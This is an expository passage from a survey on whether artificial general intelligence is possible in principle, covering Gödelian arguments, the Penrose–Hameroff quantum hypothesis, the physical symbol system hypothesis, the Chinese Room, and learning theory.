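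But a machine can also make mistakes and correct them. Mathematicians used naive set theory, which turned out to be inconsistent, without asserting every possible statement, and they changed the axioms after finding the contradictions. Lucas fairly calls it irrational for a machine to avoid contradictions by an arbitrary rule, such as rejecting whichever of two conflicting statements has the longer proof, but he doesn't show that a machine couldn't revise its assumptions for better reasons. He answers that a self-correcting machine's rules of revision can be put into a formal system, but a person would still have to know that this system was consistent.

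Another reply disputes the premise that a machine's statements are the theorems of a formal system. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes an artificial subject from the computer it runs on. In a language model, for example, the computer multiplies numbers by exact rules, but the text it prints may contain guesses, errors and contradictions. A sound description of the computer would prove statements about which words it prints, but not that those words are true.

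### Penrose's version of 1994

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers agrees but sees no threat to AI, because people might use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

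Penrose tried to exclude that possibility by arguing that if people were the system F, they could inspect its axioms and rules and see that the axioms are true and the rules valid. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and possibly nobody could see that they are valid.

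*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose I am F, meaning that F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, given the supposition, I know that F is sound.
3. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the larger system F′. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so I know that F′ is sound.
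4. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
6. But if I am F and I know it, my powers are those of F′. So I can see a truth that I cannot see, which is a contradiction.

Penrose's conclusion was "I cannot be F after all". Chalmers notes that, strictly, the argument shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F. Even this weaker conclusion would mean that neuroscientists could never discover which algorithm a person's mathematical reasoning follows.

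Chalmers locates the fault in the assumption that I know my reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even if I am not a machine. He uses "belief" to mean unassailable mathematical conviction. He assumes that whenever I can assert a statement, I can also assert that I believe it, and that I know this about myself. He also assumes that I know I draw the obvious conclusions from my beliefs, that I can do ordinary arithmetic, and that I can assert that I never believe a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

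1. By Gödel's method, construct a sentence G for which I can prove that G is true exactly if I do not believe G.
2. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it. From G itself I would conclude that I did not believe it. So I would believe a contradiction.
3. I am certain that I never believe a contradiction, so I conclude that I do not believe G.
4. But that is what G amounts to, so I can now assert G, and therefore I believe G.
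5. By the second step, I believe a contradiction after all.

Chalmers's derivation of the contradiction never assumes that a program could carry out human reasoning, so Penrose cannot use this kind of contradiction to show that no program could. The result also weakens Lucas's defence that a mind, unlike a machine, may assert its own consistency. If Lucas means that the mind is unassailably certain, Chalmers's assumptions lead to a contradiction for any mind, mechanical or not. If he means only reasonable confidence, a machine could also have good evidence of its own reliability.

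### What a mind could know about its own program

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not think he had proved it. In 1951 he concluded only that either no machine can match the human mind in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that the human mind can never prove.

Koellner sets out the reasoning with three collections of statements. F contains what some formal system can prove, K contains what an idealised human mind can prove, and T contains what is true. Suppose that K is the same as F for some system, so that a machine can match the mind. Everything in K is true, so F is sound. By Gödel's theorem, F then leaves out some true statement, so the mind cannot prove it either. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out, as Gödel had also seen, that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are.

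Koellner uses a formal theory called EAT, which combines arithmetic with principles about knowledge and truth, to find out whether the incompleteness theorems settle the matter. He deliberately makes the idealised mind very powerful. It knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. It also draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, makes no mistakes, and knows whenever it knows something. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson proved the following results within EAT, where Fₑ is the output of the Turing machine with number e.

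| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Some Turing machine matches the idealised mind | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine matches it | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows to be its match | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

The order of the symbols matters. Someone can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket will win. Similarly, under the incompleteness theorems, a mind can know that it is a machine but not which machine it is. Lucas needs to refute the claim that some machine matches the mind, but that claim is consistent with EAT's principles, so they cannot be used to refute it.

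EAT cannot express Penrose's second argument, which applies the notions of truth and provability to statements that contain those same notions. Unrestricted use of such notions leads to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that if Penrose needs an unrestricted notion of truth, his premises are inconsistent. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* similarly finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. That paper also constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but rejects the result as implausible because it depends on a pathological feature.

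Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests Penrose's argument in DTK, a theory that permits these self-applications but restricts them to avoid the paradoxes. The argument is invalid in DTK. Gödel's "either–or" conclusion is provable there, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted, and Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not change this.

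These analyses differ slightly from Chalmers's on the source of the contradiction. In EAT, the idealised mind can know without contradiction that whatever it can prove is true, because it cannot form the problematic sentence about its own beliefs in the theory's language. The fault may therefore lie in how Penrose combines self-knowledge with unrestricted talk of truth, and not in self-knowledge alone. On either diagnosis, the contradiction gives no reason to reject the idea that a mind is a machine.

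### Quantum events in neurons

Penrose took his argument to show that the brain must rely on a physical process that no computer can simulate. Known physics offered no accepted example, so he proposed a new one. In quantum mechanics a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, and yet a measurement finds only one of them. Penrose suggested that gravity makes large superpositions collapse by themselves, after a time of about

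τ ≈ ħ / E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of matter. He also conjectured that the outcomes of such collapses are not computable.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help give cells their shape and transport material inside them. Penrose and Hameroff proposed that superpositions spread through the microtubules of many neurons and collapse together in a coordinated way. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, the formula requires an energy of only about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

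The superposition would have to survive that long. Brain tissue is warm and wet, and collisions with surrounding molecules and the electrical pull of nearby ions rapidly destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The relevant neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than either.

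Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński objected in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled the superpositions they had in mind. They calculated that these would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. They suggested that ordered water and layers of charged particles around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer.

Recent experiments have increased interest in quantum effects in microtubules, but they do not test uncomputability. In 2024 Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, though ordinary chemistry might explain that part. In the same year, Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that large networks of the amino acid tryptophan,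 which occurs in microtubules, emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that persists at room temperature. The neuroscientist Michael Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the accumulated evidence supports a quantum theory of consciousness. However, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found none of the radiation predicted by the simplest theory of gravitational collapse, although it did not rule out other versions of the theory.

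Standard quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can, so even a long-lived superposition in a working neuron would not be enough to support Penrose's view. The collapses would also have to be uncomputable, as he conjectured. An experiment could hardly establish this directly, because any finite list of results fits some computable rule. Penrose would need independent support for a theory that predicts uncomputable collapses, and at present the main argument for such a theory is the Gödelian argument itself.

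### Two impossibility proofs from 2025

Lucas and Penrose tried to identify something that people can do and machines cannot. More recent proofs often establish a limit on algorithms but depend on the undefended assumption that people are free of it. Such proofs can be tested by checking whether their premises would also rule out human intelligence.

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field and so unlock previously unknown functional capabilities. They offer a proof that no algorithm can show functional capabilities it did not already have, and conclude that no AI can be truly creative in science, art, sport or anything else. They accept that an algorithm can combine and rearrange its existing capabilities.

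Allowing combinations of existing capabilities concedes a great deal, because engineers can build every digital circuit from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. With enough memory, such circuits can run any program. Given this concession, the theorem excludes no behaviour that a computer could produce, such as writing a new proof or designing a new engine, and implies only that such behaviour should not count as new.

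People may not pass the test either. A person's brain develops from genes and experience according to physical laws, and if a computer can simulate that process, human inventions are also rearrangements of what already existed. Mappouras and Rossides discuss what their proof means for the origins of human intelligence, but to separate people from machines, they need evidence that human creativity is not algorithmic, which a theorem about algorithms can't supply. Most people also fall short of their definition, because they never give any field a new capability.

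Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier", also from 2025, is a broader claim. He considers an algorithm that must choose an answer to every problem in an infinite and unlistable set. He argues that, for any permitted size of error, the algorithm's answer to some problem will be at least that far from the best one. He bases this on Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

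Rice's theorem does not support Schlereth's conclusion. The theorem rules out a universal test for a property, but programs with that property can still exist. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it doubles its input, yet a program that adds its input to itself does double it. Even if Schlereth's conclusion were true, it would only mean that every algorithm, like every person, does badly on some problem. People and machines also never face an unlistable set of problems, because every question that someone can write down is a finite string of symbols, and a computer can list all such strings.

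Schlereth draws three further limits from his barrier, and each has a similar weakness:

- He argues that an algorithm with a finite set of symbols cannot form a concept outside that set, so that a machine limited to Newton's physics could not arrive at relative time. But Einstein explained relative time with an ordinary alphabet and ordinary mathematical notation. New concepts can come from new combinations of old symbols.
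- He argues that an algorithm cannot step outside its own framework of rules. But a fixed program can write, test and adopt new rules, much as a universal machine can run programs that its designer never imagined.
- He argues that learning breaks down when extreme events are so common that a quantity has no finite average. Yet such a quantity still has a median, which ordinary statistical methods can estimate. People who live with extreme events have no finite average to learn from either.

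Schlereth grants that people who decide uncomputable questions may be wrong. If wrong answers are acceptable, a machine can decide such questions too, for example by stopping after an hour and giving its best guess.

### Accuracy, trust and self-verification

A sound theorem in this area has a more careful conclusion. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system cannot have all of the following properties:

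- **Accurate:** it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted:** a certain group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person can give a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The simplest version of their proof adapts the one for the halting problem. Let A be an AI system that examines a program and outputs "always stops", "does not always stop" or "no verdict". Let P be a program that runs A on P's own code. If A outputs "always stops", P runs forever; otherwise, P stops at once.

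If A answered that P always stops, the answer would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it. P therefore always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, but A itself can never give that answer.

This version assumes that A always finishes. In the full proof, the program receives a supposed complete record of A's run and checks that each step is valid, instead of running A itself, so it cannot get stuck waiting for A. Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same limit for certain problems in planning and in finding paths through networks, and a related one for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities with their answers.

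They do not claim that people can outdo every machine. Unlike Lucas, they explicitly assume that A is trusted, and this assumption lets people draw the conclusion that A cannot. The limit applies equally to people. Suppose that Alice is never wrong, that Bob assumes so, and that a program is written to run for ever if Alice declares that it stops, and to stop otherwise. Bob can prove that the program stops, but Alice cannot declare this without making it false. So nobody whom others rightly regard as infallible would be "human-level" by this definition. A typical person is not infallible and cannot solve every problem that somebody else can, so the theorem is no obstacle to AGI. It does matter to anyone who wants a system that never errs, has its users' complete trust, and matches people on every problem.

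In a November 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) reopens the question of what a machine can verify about itself. Artemov accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that it prevents PA from proving its own consistency. The sentence that PA cannot prove is a single general statement, "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". In formal arithmetic, "every x" covers more than the ordinary whole numbers, because PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large elements. No real proof is coded by such an element.

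Artemov therefore replaces the single sentence with an infinite series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. He describes a procedure that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA of the statement about n. The procedure works out how complex the formulas in the proof coded by n are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line of the proof is true in this sense. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line. PA can prove that the procedure always works.

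Artemov argues that this undermines Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can prove its own consistency after all. The result does refute the claim that no formal system can prove its own consistency in any sense. But Lucas needs only one truth that the machine cannot prove, and PA still cannot prove the single general sentence stating its consistency, which anyone who accepts PA has good reason to believe. Lucas's argument fails for an older reason, which is that nobody has shown that people can recognise the consistency of whatever system matches their own minds.

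### Mathematics by machine

Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could establish was PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI showed that the hypothesis is true, and therefore that the system is consistent.

The proof does not refute Lucas, because his argument is compatible with a machine proving any particular theorem. It implies only that each consistent machine will fail to prove some truth specific to that machine. In principle, a simple program could find every theorem of a formal system by listing all possible proofs and checking each one, though for a deep theorem this search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

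The 2026 results do challenge the idea that finding difficult proofs in a reasonable time takes an insight that no computation can supply. The AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also counts against it. Whatever the models contributed came from programs running on ordinary computers. A defender of Penrose could reply that people guided the work, or that the models learned from centuries of human mathematics. Human guidance would weaken the evidence to the extent that people supplied the decisive ideas. Learning from earlier work is a weaker objection, because mathematicians learn from it too.

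## The hypothesis that symbol processing is enough for intelligence (from 1976)

If the simulation argument is right, some program would give a computer a person's abilities, but the argument does not describe that program. The American AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975) proposed a general description in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976. They claimed that what they called a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action".

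As Rapaport recounts, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Newell and Simon later made this prediction more specific by saying what kind of machine it would be, and they offered twenty years of evidence.

### What a physical symbol system is

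For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a group of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression when it carries out a process that the expression designates. In a chess program, one expression might designate the position on the board and another the procedure for moving a knight.

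Newell and Simon also required that a symbol be able to designate any expression and that the system have expressions for all its own processes. The system must be able to build or alter any expression, keep expressions until something changes them, and hold an essentially unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers nearly meet these conditions.

The hypothesis combines two claims:

- **Sufficiency:** people can organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence.
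- **Necessity:** any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

By general intelligence, Newell and Simon meant behaviour with the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity, which is close to AGI. If symbol processing is sufficient for general intelligence, AGI is feasible in principle. One generally intelligent program would prove this, because a physical symbol system is a universal machine and any large enough one could run the same program. A generally intelligent system without symbols would refute the claim that symbol processing is necessary, but that would only mean that other kinds of system could be intelligent too.

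The strength of the first claim depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes a reading on which the 0s and 1s in a computer count, whether or not anyone can tell what they stand for. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected that sufficiency is then "a given" for everyone except dualists and mystics. On that reading, the hypothesis adds little to the simulation argument. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell treated it as a further hypothesis that his technical notion of a symbol covers the symbols people use every day.

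### Evidence from programs and from people

Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove by logic alone that symbols and intelligence are connected, so they called their claim an empirical generalisation. They compared it to the germ theory of disease. Doctors used that theory to decide what kind of cause to look for, and it gained support as they found particular germs. AI researchers similarly tested the claim by picking a task that requires intelligence and writing a program to do it.

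By 1975 researchers had written programs for puzzles, scheduling, language and vision. Within ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from just playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon, who developed the General Problem Solver with Cliff Shaw from 1957, aimed to make it general by keeping its method of solving problems separate from the facts about each task. The program compared its current state with its goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet apply that operation, it made the missing conditions its next goal. In the same way, someone who wants to get to a distant city could cover the distance by plane, but planes leave from airports, so the next goal is to get to the airport.

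The evidence for necessity came from psychology. Researchers asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from transcripts of these sessions. Newell and Simon also treated the lack of a rival theory as evidence, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had explained complex problem-solving in nearly as much detail as a program does.

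This evidence was weak for so general a claim. Each program worked in a narrow field, and success in many narrow fields does not guarantee success in all of them together. People who think aloud report only what they can put into words, which favours theories about symbols. The lack of a rival theory also stopped counting as evidence once neural networks improved.

Newell and Simon also hypothesised that symbol systems solve problems by searching through possible solutions. They recognised that a real system can examine only a few of these, so its intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next. Two philosophers doubted that a program could make that choice.

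### Skill, context and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the assumptions behind symbolic AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people usually see what matters in a situation without consulting facts and rules. A rule applies only in some contexts, so a machine would need another rule to recognise the context, and another to apply that one. He thought practical skill ends this regress for people. He and his brother Stuart later gave the example of driving. A beginner changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an expert changes gear by feel and no longer follows the rule.

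Turing had answered a similar objection in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behaviour, the natural laws that govern a person's body. Even if no rules of conduct cover everything a driver does, her brain may still obey laws that a computer can simulate. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts against the plan of writing down an expert's knowledge, and perhaps against the claim that intelligence requires symbol processing, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. A machine can also learn a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules.

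Jerry Fodor's objection concerned relevance. The original frame problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 was a difficulty in logic. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, stating case by case what each action leaves unchanged could take nearly 100,000 axioms. Logicians later found much shorter ways to state what stays the same. Fodor thought the real problem was deeper, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other.

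Fodor illustrated the point with an invented word, "fridgeon", which applies to every particle in the universe whenever his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes a fact about every particle. People see at once that these changes don't matter, but a program would need some way to tell them from the changes that do. It cannot check everything, because even 1,000 beliefs form about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations.

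These numbers rule out exhaustive search, but nobody has shown that judging relevance requires it. People often overlook relevant facts, and AGI needs to do only about as well as they do. Language models now make many everyday judgments of relevance without examining every combination of facts. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that they have this breadth because they use natural language, which makes general inference computationally tractable. Whether or not language is the reason, the models' performance counts against the suspicion that computers cannot judge relevance in practice.

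### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots to challenge the claim that intelligence requires symbol processing. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes robots with no central model of their surroundings. In one, the lowest layer of control steered the robot away from obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to movement, and higher layers could override lower ones. Another robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans.

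Brooks pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than to get from those animals to human reasoning. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once perception and action are in place. But how long evolution took to produce an ability is weak evidence of its difficulty, since that also depends on which abilities happened to help animals survive.

The robots showed that a machine can behave usefully without explicit symbols. They did not refute Newell and Simon's claim, which was about general intelligence, because a robot that collects cans can do far fewer kinds of things than a person can. They also weren't evidence against AGI on computers, since electronic processors controlled them.

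### The Chinese Room

The most famous objection comes from Searle (1980). In *Minds, brains, and programs*, he imagined being locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a story and some questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands nothing of the story. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding.

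Searle's argument leaves open whether machines can behave intelligently, because his thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect. He also held that machines can think, because people are machines that think, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He denied only that running the right program is enough to make something think.

If AGI is defined by performance, then Searle's argument gives no reason to think it is impossible. The argument also doesn't contradict the sufficiency claim, as long as "general intelligent action" means behaviour. Searle was arguing against a stronger claim that he found in Newell and Simon's earlier work, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

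He answered several replies, three of which bear on other theories of AGI:

- **The systems reply** is that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. This assumes that he would notice any understanding that the memorised process produced, which defenders of the reply deny.
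- **The robot reply** is that a computer with cameras and limbs would understand, because its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols.
- **The brain simulator reply** is that a program might copy every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man operating water pipes arranged like those neurons, and thought that neither he nor the pipes would understand.

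The last reply describes the same machine as the simulation argument. Searle grants that this machine would give the right answers, and the simulation argument depends only on that.

### What the rulebook must contain

Searle never explained how the rulebook works. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the simplest possibility, a table of conversations and replies like the one in Aaronson's thought experiment. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, works out how big such a table would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000ⁿ strings of n words:

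| Words in the conversation so far | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 20 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

A table for 20 words would need about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table for 100 words, with about 1,300 bits for each reply, would take up about 10⁴⁰³ bits.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but the table would be too large even without them. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words. A rulebook of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, has room for about six billion separate replies of 1,300 bits, enough for less than one in 10⁹⁰ of those conversations. If it still gives good replies to most of them, it must use the same rules to reply to a vast number of conversations that nobody listed, and in that sense any compact system that passes the test must generalise.

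Arithmetic shows how a short rule can replace a long list. A multiplication table for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. The method taught in school needs only the products of single digits and some rules for carrying, which Choi estimates take roughly 800 bits together. It also works for numbers of any length, given enough paper.

Choi turns this contrast into a measure, which he calls intelligence density:

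I = log₂ N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and C is the length of its full description in bits. For a lookup table, I shrinks towards zero as the table grows. For the multiplication method, there are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so I ≈ 6.6n / 800. This is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit ones. In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a subject if I grows without limit while C stays fixed.

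The measure counts different outputs, whether or not they are correct, and Choi concedes that a truly random source would technically score well. It is useful here because it separates generalisation from storage. Block used his table to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent, but nobody could build a table that large. The counting argument shows what a compact rulebook would have to be like, but it does not prove that one exists.

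For subjects where people can specify what counts as a correct answer, Choi also claims to refute Searle's premise that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for meaning. He defines meaning in these subjects as the selection and ordering of functions that yields correct answers, a definition Searle would reject. Choi leaves consciousness aside and accepts that he has reframed rather than refuted Searle's further claim about where the mind's directedness towards the world comes from.

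### Neural networks and the two claims

Language models support the sufficiency claim in its weak sense, because they run on digital computers, but they give less support to the programme Newell and Simon had in mind. Newell's later system SOAR explicitly stored and manipulated symbols, whereas a language model represents information as long lists of numbers called vectors. Yet *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even GPT-3 solved school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning.

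The evidence on whether intelligence requires symbol processing is harder to interpret. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that symbol systems explain this while ordinary neural networks do not. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that modern networks now show a similar ability to recombine familiar parts. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data had. These abilities are therefore no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols in a way that networks do not. But the networks learned from language and computer code, which are symbolic systems.

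Networks may also have developed symbols of their own. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether their vectors encode items paired with positions. A small example shows the idea. Let A = 1 and C = 3, and let the vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1] stand for first and second place. Multiplying each letter by its place and adding the results gives:

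- CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]
- AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

Adding the letters without their places would give 4 both times and lose the order.

McCoy's team fitted a formula of this kind to each network's vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still worked. Ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters still answered correctly at least 99.98% of the time. The team found similar structure in seven large language models. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" to a different position in the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

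McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that symbolic structure is important for intelligence, since networks develop it without being designed to. The editing experiment is the strongest part of their case, because it shows that the structure affects behaviour. But they chose tasks that people already regarded as symbolic, and specified the possible positions themselves. The experiments also did not test Newell and Simon's other requirements, that a system have expressions for its own processes and carry those processes out. Symbol-like structure may be useful, or even unavoidable, for some tasks, but that would not mean every intelligent system is a physical symbol system.

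### Grounding without a body

Symbols may mean nothing to a machine that has no contact with what they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Supporters of embodied cognition conclude that intelligence needs a body.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept the need for contact but not for a body. They define grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and something outside them, and embodiment as presence in physical space. Their argument treats intelligence as a combination of four abilities:

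1. Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics.
2. Motivation requires ranking some states above others, and the ranking must come from something outside the symbols.
3. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, which an agent can do in a digital environment with consistent rules.
4. Learning from experience requires feedback about which states are better. Programs have already mastered chess and Go in this way without bodies.

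In one thought experiment, a language model works on the internet, writes its own tools, keeps files as a memory and earns money by selling software, with a person helping only when the model asks. The model itself doesn't need a body to do this job.

The argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is stronger than the argument that it needs grounding. If these four abilities are enough for intelligence, and a machine can have all four without a body, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But it doesn't follow that intelligence requires all four abilities. Ma and Narayanan try to show that it does by arguing that prediction alone satisfies none of five established definitions of intelligence. They also suggest that interaction solves the Chinese Room problem, but Searle had already answered this in his response to the robot reply. Interaction can improve what a machine does, but that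 improvement doesn't show whether the machine understands.

Ma and Narayanan concede that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, though they think a machine could in principle learn it from images and sound. They also expect artificial intelligence to come first from embodied systems, because realistic digital environments are so hard to build. How much this concession matters for AGI depends on how many of a typical person's cognitive tasks require physical intuition.

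## What neural networks can represent and what can be learned (from 1984)

Newell and Simon's programs followed rules that people had written. A neural network learns its rules from examples, so a theory of what it can do has to cover what it can learn as well as what it can compute.

### Learning with a small chance of failure

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined learning mathematically in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule and must output a rule of its own. Its rule may be slightly wrong, and an unlucky sample may make it badly wrong. In the form now standard, a class of rules is learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every rule in the class and every source of examples. The algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The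 number of examples and the computing time it needs must grow no faster than some power of 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many rules it has to choose from. Suppose it considers a finite set of |H| rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all m examples.

1. A bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases, fits a random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
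2. It fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The probability that any bad rule fits them all is therefore less than |H| e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, a spam filter might use ten yes-or-no facts about each email and be limited to "and" rules, such as "it contains a link and the sender is unknown". A rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives (10.99 + 3.00) / 0.1, or 140 examples. With 100 facts there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ rules, but 1,129 examples are enough.

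A learner that considers every possible rule about 100 facts cannot generalize from examples. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of facts, and an arbitrary rule may label each one either way, so the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. If all combinations are equally likely, it will guess half of the unseen ones correctly, so it has to see 80% of them, about 10³⁰, to reduce its error to 10%. The filter needs so few examples because it ignores nearly all possible rules. Such a built-in preference for some solutions over others is called an inductive bias.

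Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find a good rule quickly. It can find an "and" rule quickly by starting with every possible condition and deleting any that a spam email fails to meet. But Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of three simple threshold units can fit a set of examples is as hard as any problem in NP. Their result concerns the hardest sets of examples, and engineers routinely train far larger networks on the data they have.

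### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a very simple kind of network can represent almost anything. It has one layer of units between input and output, and computes

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the other letters apart from x stand for adjustable numbers. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any permitted error, some network of this form stays within that error everywhere in the region.

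With one input, this works because a large w makes the S-curve so steep that it is almost a step, and steps can be added into a staircase that follows any continuous curve. A staircase that starts at a height of 0.1 and adds four steps of 0.2 can follow x² between 0 and 1 to within about 0.1. For an accuracy of 0.01, 49 smaller steps are enough.

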